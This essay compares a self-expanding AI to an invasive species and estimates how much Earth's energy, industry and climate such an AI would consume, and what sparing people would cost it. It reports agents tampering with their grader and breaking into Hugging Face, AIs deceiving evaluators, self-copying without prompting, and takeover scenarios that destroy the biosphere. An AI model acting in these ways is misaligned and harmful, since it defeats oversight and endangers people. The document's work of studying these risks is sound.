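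Other living things have fewer defences. Forests can't stop human industry from clearing them, and they couldn't stop an AI's machines either. African elephants' wariness did not protect them from rifles. Many now depend on human laws and guards, which would also have to protect them from an AI.

A lack of shared history does not guarantee harm. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) describes how species that evolved separately can benefit each other when their ranges overlap, because each happens to have traits that suit the other. European honeybees, for example, pollinate sunflowers native to North America. AIs and people might also get along by luck, and AI developers are trying to make that outcome more likely.

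### How fast the newcomer changes

African animals lived with hunters whose skills improved over millions of years. An elephant generation lasts about 25 years, so elephants had some 80,000 generations to adapt over two million years. AI could change much faster. Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that genetic mutations are small and random, whereas an AI that designs its own successor might produce one that has little in common with itself.

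People don't have to wait for evolution either, since they can change a rule or rewrite a program within days. Early failures also give them practice. Lo and Zhao recount a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents could make people warier, just as clumsy early hunters may have made African animals warier. But they would prepare people poorly for an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to succeed.

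### Competing AIs

Several AIs of similar strength might keep one another from taking the whole planet, but together they might leave no more room for existing life than a single AI would. When two vigorous weeds compete for a field, each gets a smaller share, but the grass gets no more room.

Competition could even make AIs less helpful. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage of AIs that share the same technology grows more slowly if it spends resources on helping people. Its help makes the human population larger and more capable, which supports every lineage, including those that didn't help. The helpful lineage falls behind the others unless people specifically reward it. Rival AIs would therefore protect people only if at least one strong AI needed them or cared about them.

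### Dependence on human labour

The best protection at present is that AIs can't maintain themselves. People mine the metals, make the chips, build the power stations and lay the cables. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that a superintelligent AI would recognize this dependence and try to preserve humanity. It compares the AI's need for people to our need for the plants that produce oxygen. Samuel Butler made a similar suggestion about machines in 1863.

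Lo and Zhao's model shows that dependence alone is not enough to favour AIs that help people. AIs of one lineage share software and computers, so a single fault can stop many of them at once. Helping people slows the lineage's growth somewhat in ordinary years, but it saves the lineage after a failure if people restore the helpful AIs first.

An invented example shows how this works. In nine years out of ten, helpful copies double in number and selfish copies triple. In the other year, a shared failure strikes. People restore half of the helpful copies, while only 1% of the selfish copies recover. If a share *f* of the lineage is helpful in every year, its numbers multiply over the long run by an average yearly factor of

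(3 − *f*)^0.9 × (0.01 + 0.49*f*)^0.1.

| Share of copies that are helpful | Yearly growth factor if 1% of selfish copies recover | Yearly growth factor if 20% recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 2.29 |
| 28% | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| All | 1.74 | 1.74 |

If selfish copies rarely recover, the lineage grows fastest when 28% of its copies help people. If more than 12.5% of selfish copies can recover, it grows fastest when all its copies are selfish.

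Lo and Zhao's own model has similar thresholds. Selection favours AIs that give no help if people are too bad at telling helpful AIs from selfish ones, or if AIs are too good at restoring themselves. The arrangement may also break down over time. As AIs multiply, people can restore a smaller share of them. People may also leave others to check which AIs are helpful, since checking takes effort and benefits everyone. Even AIs that remain partly helpful can do enough harm to shrink the human population. In the model, however, AIs that cannot restore themselves at all never drive the human population to zero, because they become scarcer as it declines.

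An AI that expanded into space would stop depending on people early. If it could run mines and factories on asteroids without them, it could presumably do the same on Earth. Richards and colleagues accepted that an AI might decide people were unnecessary if machines did all the mining, shipping, construction and chip-making, but they thought such automation was far off and that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI would turn on people while it needed them, but little reassurance about what it would do once it no longer did.

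### Domesticated or feral

Invasive species inherit strong drives to feed and breed. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that competition would give AIs similar drives. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI evolution is closer to domestication, because developers and customers choose which AIs to copy and can choose obedient ones, as breeders chose docile animals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that nothing in AI development would produce a desire to dominate, and predicts that AIs will be too eager to please.

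Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding is so safe. Farmers can breed cows for more milk without making them harder to control, but breeding AIs for intelligence also makes them better at deceiving people. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that developers must judge complex AIs by their behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. If an AI fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

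Harris's model supports the concern about deception. If an AI's reproduction depends on its real ability plus its success in fooling human evaluators, selection increases both. Harris suggests people could reduce this danger by basing reproduction on objective tests instead of their own judgement.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. Boudry repeats this in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but thinks the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit prompting.

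Pigs show that domestication may offer little protection after an escape. People bred them for thousands of years, yet feral pigs are now destructive pests in North America and Australia. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI behaviour established under human control fades after control ends unless people keep rewarding it.

The domestication argument is strongest for today's AIs, whose reproduction people largely control. It doesn't refute the argument from instrumental convergence, since an AI could gather resources to pursue its goal without inheriting any drive to dominate. Boudry considers the convergence argument weaker than the evolutionary one because it relies on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

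### What causes extinctions

People often compare AI to a more intelligent species. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* describes the argument that humans control the world because of their superior cognitive abilities, so they would lose control to an AI with greater abilities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". AI Impacts also lists the objections that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, and that human power may come less from individual intelligence than from the knowledge people share and store.

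Richards and colleagues argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by altering the climate or its habitat, and that it doesn't need greater intelligence to do so. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, may have changed the atmosphere enough to help cause a mass extinction. They argue that none of the three causes applied to AI in 2023, because AIs couldn't hunt people, people supplied all their resources, and people controlled their effect on the climate.

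This objection is sound against arguments that rely on intelligence alone, but it also means that an AI could be dangerous without being smarter than people. A fungus has driven dozens of frog species extinct, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

An expanding optimizer could meet two of Richards and colleagues' conditions without hunting anyone. It would compete for land, energy and materials, and its industry could alter the climate. Müller and colleagues' warning depends on this competition, since they expect any efficiently self-replicating system to eventually divert resources that people need. The Devonian plants may be a closer comparison than a predator, because they might have destroyed other species just by growing.

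### Abilities that no invader has

The ash borer kills ash trees and leaves oaks standing because it can eat little besides ash. An AI's industry could run on sunlight, fuel or uranium and build with many kinds of rock and metal, so it would be much less likely to leave a large part of the habitat unused. It would not need to eat living things, so it would harm them mostly by taking their space or changing their surroundings.

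An AI could also plan ahead. Unlike a beetle, which can't foresee that it will run out of trees, it could predict the damage it would do and the ways people might try to stop it. Foresight makes deliberate restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since Clark's forest owner had foresight and still felled the trees. It would also help an AI avoid the controls that might otherwise limit it.

Coordination also has mixed effects. Copies of an AI could all follow a policy of sparing Earth, but they could also divide up the work of taking it over. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, this kind of cooperation makes large groups dangerous.

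The most hopeful difference between AIs and invasive species is that AIs learn from human writing and are trained by people who want them to behave well. But an AI could understand human values without acting on them, and those values haven't always protected other species. People rescued the white rhinoceros but exterminated the moa. An AI would spare people if it treated them as good people treat one another, but might not if it treated them as farmers treat wildlife. Even a weak concern for people might keep some of them alive.

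### What carries over from ecology

For an AI, Earth seems closer to an introduction site than to a native range. Human control and the need for human labour give Earth some protection today, but an AI that could expand without people would no longer need their labour and might also have escaped their control. The ecological record therefore gives little support to the idea that an AI would spare Earth because it originated there.

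We can't estimate the chance of a harmful AI from the share of introduced species that become pests, even if that share is only one in a thousand. The figure comes from organisms with limited diets and inherited habits, many of which arrived in small numbers and died out.

Population models apply better to AI, because programs, like beetles, can be added to a population or lost from it. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, propose assessing the risks of AI with indicators from theoretical ecology. They illustrate the method by deriving three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems, and discuss its limitations. Any such indicator needs good measurements to be useful in practice. Crawley and Tanaka, for instance, say that finding a real takeoff threshold would require data on how the abilities of AI groups change with group size.

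Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest what to check before an AI system can "become a lineage":

- whether it can create new copies or instances by itself
- whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can produce new variants
- whether some variants do better than others, for example by earning more or evading detection
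- whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers or robots

These checks could show when people were losing their role as breeders. They would be less useful for a single AI with one fixed goal, since it could take over land and energy without evolving.

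## How much would an expanding AI need from Earth in its first years?

An AI built by people would start with almost nothing outside Earth. Until it had working mines and factories in space, nearly all its energy, metal and machinery would have to come from this planet. During this *Earth-bound phase*, it could grow only as far as Earth could supply and cool it. Earth would look unimportant only once the AI could use the rest of the Sun's light, because the planet receives less than a billionth of it.

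*On Eating the Sun*, a forum essay, predicts that machines will consume most of the Sun within 10,000 years. Working out how to do this would take a lot of computing, and the essay argues that consuming Earth would probably provide more than enough energy for it. Earth would then matter as an early source of energy, even if it added little to the final total.

### The energy ladder

Human society uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts of power. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly 10,000 times as much. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of this and reflects the rest. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in total.

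An industry that grows by copying itself climbs this ladder in doublings. To get from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output, it would have to double

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 44

times. After about 13 of those doublings, it would be using as much energy as Earth gets from the Sun. Although Earth receives so little of the Sun's light, nearly a third of the doublings could take place here. If every doubling took equally long, they would also take up nearly a third of the time.

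An AI would not have to make all 13 on Earth. It could start moving into space after three or four, and the damage it caused on Earth would depend largely on how soon it did so.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the planet warms until it sheds as much heat as it receives. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to estimate the warming from industry. If *q* is the extra heat as a share of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and *T*₀ is the present average temperature of 288 K (15°C), the warming is

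Δ*T* = *T*₀[(1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1].

For *q* = 0.01, this gives about 0.7 K. Today's waste heat is far less, averaging about 0.04 watts per square metre over the globe. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre.

Balbi and Lingam take three thresholds for dangerous warming from earlier research. Rapid warming of 6 K might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species depend on one another. Warming of 12 K could make large areas too hot for people and most other mammals to live in. Warming of about 42 K makes the upper atmosphere so moist that the planet can lose its water to space.

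| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 K | 6 |
| 9% | 6 K | 9 |
| 18% | 12 K | 10 |
| 72% | 42 K | 12 |

Growth would therefore become dangerous to life after about nine doublings. There would be little notice, because the first six doublings would cause less warming than people have already caused, and the next three would threaten most ecosystems.

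Balbi and Lingam say the formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts per square metre and warms the planet by about 3 K in the long run. At the same rate, waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre, would cause nearly 2 K of warming instead of 0.7 K. Warming would then reach 6 K after about eight doublings of waste heat.

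Machines can stand more heat than animals can, so industry could continue after it had killed most life, but not for long. By the simple formula, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water between the 13th and 14th doublings, and about 750°C at the 20th. An AI could make room for more waste heat by shading Earth from the Sun, since each watt of sunlight it blocked would let it release one more watt of heat. Even in complete darkness, keeping the planet at its present temperature would limit industry to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, again about 13 doublings. The darkness would kill plants long before industry reached that limit.

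The energy source affects these figures somewhat. Solar panels on the ground capture energy that was arriving anyway, but they are darker than most ground, so they absorb light that Earth would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they collect. If a panel turns a fifth of that sunlight into electricity, each watt of electricity comes with 1.5 watts of extra heat. A typical nuclear plant releases about three watts of heat per watt of electricity, so switching from nuclear power to solar would delay the same warming by only one doubling of electricity use.

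Solar farms would also run out of land before they overheated the planet. Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, such panels yield 40 watts. Covering the Sahara with them would supply about 20 times today's human energy use, and covering all the land on Earth would supply about 330 times, or a little over eight doublings. An AI that relied on nuclear fusion would need much less land. Heat would limit it long before fuel did, because the deuterium in the oceans could power industry a thousand times as large as today's for more than 20 million years.

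### Factories, metal and people

Earth's most useful resource for a young AI is the industry people have already built. The world's steelworks make about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. If an AI started instead with a single 100-tonne factory that doubled its own mass every year, the factory would take about 24 years to match the mass of one year's steel. The AI could skip those years by taking over existing industry or trading with it.

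Much of this industry would be hard to reproduce off Earth. *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published on Centauri Dreams, points out that making metal takes carbon or hydrogen to strip oxygen from the ore, materials to help remove impurities, and furnace linings that survive extreme heat, which must themselves be made in a furnace. The metallurgist knows of no study that shows how to start this cycle using only the loose rock and dust on the Moon or an asteroid. An AI could get around the problem by shipping the first linings from Earth, but that would add to what it needed from Earth.

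The AI would also need human workers until robots could replace them. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, precision gearboxes currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, and actual output is about a thirtieth of that. At 500,000 a year, replacing the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers one for one would take about 7,000 years. The AI would need fewer than 3.6 billion robots, because a robot can work longer hours than a person and the AI would not need every human job done. The gearbox limit should also rise as suppliers expand.

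### The energy in living things

In *but why would the ai kill us*, Nate Soares argues that an indifferent AI might burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he warns that the figure is old.

The figure is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in trees. Burning them all would release 2.1 × 10²² joules, at about 39 million joules per kilogram of carbon. Spread over the world's land, that is about 1.4 × 10⁸ joules per square metre, or nine days of average sunlight. A rainforest holds several times the average and a desert almost nothing. The total equals about two days of the sunlight that the whole planet absorbs, including the oceans.

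The energy stored in the whole biosphere would run today's civilization for about 37 years, so it might interest an AI in its first few doublings. But the proved reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about twice as much energy, and people have already built the mines, wells and pipelines. Fresh wood is about half water, and the AI would have to cut, move and dry it. By the tenth doubling, the whole biosphere would supply the AI for less than two weeks.

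Replying to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called energy from the biosphere a rounding error and thought it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialization would wreck the climate. The numbers support him, since greenhouse gases now trap nearly 70 times as much heat as human industry releases directly. An AI that ran its factories on coal could therefore overheat Earth many doublings before its waste heat became important. But Soares's argument needs only a small net gain, which some forests would probably provide if the AI was clearing the land anyway.

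### How fast industry could double

Population growth limits human industry, because new factories need workers. If robots could do all the work, the limit would be how quickly machines could make more machines. Suppose a factory complex makes new equipment at a rate of 69% of its own value a year, after replacing what wears out. If the new equipment starts contributing at once, the complex doubles in about a year. If it takes a year to start contributing, doubling takes about 1.6 years. A delay of several years, which is normal for a power station today, would slow growth much more.

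In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, a physicist estimated that the economy could double roughly once a year if labour were free, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The estimate was based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The interview also covers why scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and why such an economy would favour cheap, disposable infrastructure. A bridge that lasts a century is a poor investment if the economy will be a thousand times as large in ten years. Disposable infrastructure would be bad for Earth because it implies quick construction and a lot of scrap.

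Even faster copying is physically possible, since duckweed can double in about two days and some bacteria in less than an hour. But these organisms build themselves from simple ingredients under good conditions, and nobody has made a machine that can build itself from rock.

Current growth is much slower. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, and thinks output can't rise far above this trend until new factories open. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, doubling about every 35 years.

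| Doubling time | Years until waste heat warms Earth by 0.7 K | Years until 6 K | Years until 42 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 years | 18 | 28 | 37 |
| 35 years | About 210 | About 320 | About 430 |

The table starts from all of today's energy use. An AI that controlled only 1% of it would need six or seven more doublings to reach the same point. The one-year figure is an estimate for an economy that doesn't exist yet, so it is much less certain than the other two.

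### Computers in orbit

Companies have already begun to move some computing into space. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a project called Starmind. In its application, SpaceX described the system as a first step towards a civilization that can use the Sun's full power (quoted in FCC, 2026). A few days after the licence, Nvidia unveiled computing hardware for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

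The satellites may be a long way off. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite. It wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches, but regulators have approved or cleared only about 145 a year for Starship, its largest rocket. In the four independent cost models Canales reviewed, orbital computing costs from about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's licence, but the consultancy BCG similarly estimated 2.5 to 3 times.

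Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives a more optimistic forecast for the 2030s. Solar panels in the right orbit collect three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground, and radiators can probably shed the heat at a reasonable cost. The price of launches matters most. It was about $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026 and would have to fall to about $100 for orbital data centres to match the cost of those on the ground. That would take rockets whose two stages could each fly about ten times. Even then, nobody could replace failed chips, and the model assumes a loss of 9% of computing power a year. In Forethought's slow scenario, about 1,100 launches put 4 gigawatts into orbit in 2031.

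These projects would move some waste heat off Earth, but they would not end the Earth-bound phase, because people would still make every chip, panel and rocket here. They would also be small, since even 100 gigawatts is less than a hundredth of human energy use. If they added that much each year, they would take 180 years to match it. To outgrow Earth, an expander needs factories in space that can build more factories.

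### Seed factories

Leaving Earth takes little energy compared with what solar equipment can collect in space. Lifting a kilogram free of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. Rockets are wasteful, and Starship burns roughly 330 million joules of methane for each kilogram it puts into low orbit. But equipment that produced 100 watts per kilogram in constant sunlight, about what SpaceX's launch figures imply, would collect that much energy in less than six weeks. Equipment as heavy per watt as that in Forethought's slow scenario would take about five months.

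If all the equipment were lifted from Earth, matching today's human energy use would take 1.2 million Starship flights, carrying 180 million tonnes of equipment that produces 100 watts per kilogram. Material from the Moon needs only about 3 million joules per kilogram to escape, and because the Moon has no air, an electric launcher could throw it into space from the surface. In 1980, NASA published a design for a lunar factory that could copy itself, with a starting package that would weigh about 100 tonnes and double in about a year.

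With a larger first shipment, the factories in space would need to double fewer times. A shipment of 100 tonnes would have to double about 21 times to match today's human energy use. A shipment of a million tonnes, about 6,700 Starship loads, would have to double only seven or eight times. Cargo for the Moon would take several times as many flights, because each ship has to refuel in orbit.

So an AI might *need* very little from Earth, perhaps a few thousand rocket loads of well-chosen machines. But it would have a reason to take much more, because a larger industry on Earth could launch more machines at the start and save years of growth in space. The value of those years is part of what the AI would give up by sparing Earth.

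The main uncertainty is whether the seed would work. Another design from 1980, for a self-copying interstellar probe, would have needed 500 years to make a copy, mainly because it gathered fuel so slowly. If off-Earth factories could not make their own chips or furnace linings, they would depend on shipments from Earth, and an AI would have to keep its suppliers here running until the factories no longer needed them.

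### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for using most of the Sun's light comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. Machines would mine Mercury, turn the material into thin mirrors and other collectors, and put these into orbit around the Sun as a Dyson swarm. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

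- A third of the sunlight that strikes a collector arrives at Mercury as usable power.
- The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material into space.
- Turning the material into collectors and putting them in place takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable.

At Mercury's distance, a square metre receives about 9,100 watts of sunlight. After losses, about 300 watts go into lifting material, which takes 9 million joules per kilogram, so each square metre lifts roughly a tonne a year. Half of that becomes collectors weighing about 3.9 kilograms per square metre. Each square metre supplies material for about 135 more every year, but these start operating only after five years. With this delay, the swarm grows to somewhat less than three times its size each year.

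Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. This estimate depends heavily on the five-year processing delay, and with a one-year delay the total would fall to about ten years. Both figures count from when fully automated machines are already at work on Mercury, so they exclude the time needed to invent the machines, build them and get them there.

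The plan has its own waste heat problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that beaming the Sun's whole output to Mercury would heat the surface to about 97,000 K. The plan needs only a small fraction of that power, but temperature scales with the fourth root of power, so the surface would still be far too hot for any solid machine. If the surface were kept below 2,000 K, around the melting point of iron and rock, lifting the whole planet would take about 850 years. At 1,000 K, it would take more than 13,000 years.

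Lighter collectors would avoid much of this delay. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. If the swarm then needed only 1% of Mercury, lifting the material would take about 14 years at 2,000 K or 230 years at 1,000 K. An AI could also mine asteroids, which shed heat more easily because they are small and spread out. The 31-year figure is therefore plausible only with a better design than the one used to calculate it, and a century or two seems just as possible.

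Earth would lose its light late in the process. On the original schedule, the five-year delay means that less than 1% of the collectors would be in place when the last of Mercury's material was launched. If the collectors were spread evenly around the Sun, they would block about a tenth of Earth's sunlight around year 34. That would cool the planet by 7 or 8 K, more than the temperature difference between the last ice age and today. By year 36, Earth would be dark unless the AI had left a gap in the collectors for it.

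### A fast case and a slow case

The Earth-bound phase ends, for practical purposes, when industry in space overtakes industry on Earth. Its length depends on how much industry the AI starts with, how fast that industry doubles, and when factories in space begin to copy themselves. Two invented cases show the range:

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use at the start | All of today's human use | 1% of it |
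| Doubling time on Earth | 1 year | 3 years |
| Self-copying industry begins in space | Year 4 | Year 30 |
| Mass of the first shipment | 180 million tonnes | 1 million tonnes |
| Doubling time in space | 8 months | 3 years |
| Space overtakes Earth if growth on Earth stops after the shipment | Year 7 | About year 63 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6 K if growth on Earth continues | Year 9 | About year 48 |

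The fast shipment would need more than 3,000 ships flying daily for a year, and more if the cargo went beyond low orbit. By then the AI's industry would be 16 times as large as today's, so the ships would use less than 1% of its yearly energy. The eight-month doubling time is close to the growth rate in the Mercury plan. The slow case assumes that robot production continues at its present pace and that learning to make metal and chips in space takes decades.

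In the fast case, an AI that stopped growing on Earth after year 4 would add less than 0.2 K of warming through waste heat. It could still do serious harm by building over farmland and forests, burning coal, or poisoning air and water. If it kept doubling on Earth too, the warming would pass 6 K only two years after it could have moved most of its industry into space.

In the slow case, people would have decades to notice the danger and respond. But if they failed to stop the AI, Earth could fare worse, because industry here would reach the 6 K mark about 15 years before there was a comparable alternative in space. The AI could limit its growth for those years, or keep growing and let the planet overheat.

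## What would sparing Earth cost an AI, and would it pay?

To spare Earth, an AI would have to give up some sunlight, which it would let through its Dyson swarm, and some time, because it would have to build more slowly or build elsewhere. If the AI had no rivals, each loss would be a tiny share of what it could eventually use. But an AI that saw no benefit in sparing Earth would not accept even a tiny loss.

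### The price in sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* estimates that an AI would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion, by leaving Earth the sunlight that strikes it. Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77.

A swarm close to the Sun would have to let through much more light than that. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and normal daylight requires a clear view of its whole disc. The light that reaches Earth therefore fills a cone that is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. Mercury's orbit is 38.7% of the way along, where the cone has a radius of

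0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,400 ≈ 429,000 km.

A hole of that size takes up

429,000² / (4 × 57,900,000²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

of a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, or about 1 part in 73,000. The hole would have to move around the swarm to stay in line with Earth. If the AI instead kept a band open all the way round, the band would take up about 0.7% of the sphere.

| | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun's real width |
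|---|---|---|
| Gap that follows Earth | 1 part in 2.2 billion | 1 part in 73,000 |
| Band that stays open all year | 1 part in 23,000 | 1 part in 135 |

Treating the Sun as a point gives much smaller figures because the cone then has no width at the Sun's end. But a hole that size would let light reach Earth from only a small patch of the real Sun. Noon would be about 1/30,000 as bright as it is now, roughly the light of a dozen full moons, which is too dim for plants to live on.

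Orbiting collectors also couldn't leave a band permanently empty, because every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice or lies within it. Each collector would have to turn edge-on to the Sun as it crossed the band, to let the light past. A collector that could do this might as well do it only when Earth was behind it, and so give up less sunlight.

The AI could also recover most of the light it let through. Only about 1/30,000 of the light passing through the moving gap would land on Earth. The rest would spread over a disc about 2.2 million km in radius by the time it reached Earth's distance from the Sun. Collectors covering that area would add about 0.04% to the swarm's area and bring the lasting loss of light back down towards Yudkowsky's figure.

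The AI would also have to manage the swarm's waste heat. If the collectors sent all of it away from Earth, the planet would depend entirely on the gap for warmth. If they shed it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now gets in sunlight, in addition to the sunlight from the gap, and would warm by more than 50 K. The AI could prevent this with a reflective screen 1.5 million km from Earth, with a hole to let sunlight through. The screen would need only about 0.003% of the area of the swarm. Sparing Earth would therefore take little material, but Earth would survive only as long as something kept the gap and the screen in place.

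### The price in time

Delay matters more than lost sunlight to an AI whose goal is to fill other galaxies. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of its eventual resources.

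The billionth is easy to check. Because space is expanding, a probe that left now at nearly the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are within about 16.5 billion light-years today, and each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses

3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of everything within reach, or one part in 5.5 billion. An AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share, since the Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years.

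| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's remaining output | Share of the galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Three years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The light that strikes Earth, for good | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |

The last figure assumes that an AI could reach about 20 billion galaxies, with 100 billion stars in each. If so, an AI bound for other galaxies would lose no more by giving up the whole solar system permanently than by waiting a ten-thousandth of a second. Earth would matter to it almost entirely because using the planet early would save time.

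The one-month estimate is harder to check, and Greenblatt gives no calculation for it. In *but why would the ai kill us*, Christiano independently guesses that keeping Earth livable enough for people would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt suggests the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause where necessary while it moved people into them, and then carry on.

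This seems possible if industry has already grown enormously. After nine doublings, an AI would have about 500 times today's industry. If steel production had grown in proportion, a month's output would be about ten tonnes per person. Growing food under lamps takes perhaps 10 kilowatts per person, which for eight billion people would be about 1% of the AI's power. But waste heat becomes dangerous after about nine doublings, so the AI would have to start on the shelters a little earlier. An AI that did most of its damage sooner, for example by burning coal, would have far less to build with.

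### Shelters or a living planet

Greenblatt's one-month figure covers only keeping people alive, perhaps only in shelters. In an extreme case of partial sparing, an AI with a slight wish to keep humans alive could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere around them.

The AI would lose more by sparing Earth fully, because it would have to do more of its growing in space. When a commenter suggested that starting from the Moon and Mercury would cause serious delays, Greenblatt estimated the delay at less than three years and probably less than one. By the calculation above, even with a three-year delay the AI would lose only about half a billionth of the galaxies within reach.

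That estimate assumes fast growth. If industry doubled only every three years and factories in space took decades to develop, an AI might have to hold back on Earth for about 15 years to avoid 6 K of warming. The loss would be about three billionths, which is still tiny for an AI that can wait.

The option that needs the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total, is to scan people's brains and run them as software, known as uploads. This would preserve neither bodies nor ecosystems. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the AI does it without people's consent and they would object even after thinking it over. The AI might also store the scans and never run them, which for the people scanned would be no different from death.

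Other animals complicate the ranking. One commenter points out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people would need far more resources to meet its obligations. Whales need an ocean, and an ecosystem is much harder to shelter than a person.

### What a rival does to the price

The cost of delay is tiny only if nobody else takes what the AI leaves. Suppose two AIs start level and each doubles its industry every year. If one of them pauses for a month to save people, it ends up with

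2^(−1/12) ≈ 0.94

times as much industry as the other, so it is about 6% behind. While both keep doubling, it stays 6% behind.

If they then divided the universe in proportion to their industry, the slower AI would get 48.6% of it instead of 50%. It would lose almost 3% of its share, about two billion times what it would lose from the same month's pause without a rival. If they fought, it might lose everything because it was 6% weaker. A year's pause would leave it with half its rival's industry.

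Expanding a few days sooner gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but it can gain one of them a great deal. This is why Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt also lists an industrial race among the cases where an AI's small wish to save people would not be enough.

The AIs could avoid the problem by pausing together, since neither would then fall behind. Each would have to trust or verify that the other had stopped. At least one of them would also have to want people to live, because two indifferent AIs could reach an agreement that did not protect people.

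An impatient AI would also lose more by sparing Earth. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose almost 1% of the total value by waiting a month. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would be less interested in taking over and more willing to make a deal with people, since much of the reward would come too late to be worth much to it.

### Why an indifferent AI would not pay

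Arnault can afford to spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, but we can infer very little from his wealth about whether he wants one. Yudkowsky does not claim that Arnault is mean. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on, so he would be unlikely to choose any particular one. An AI with no interest in Earth would be just as unlikely to choose Earth by chance.

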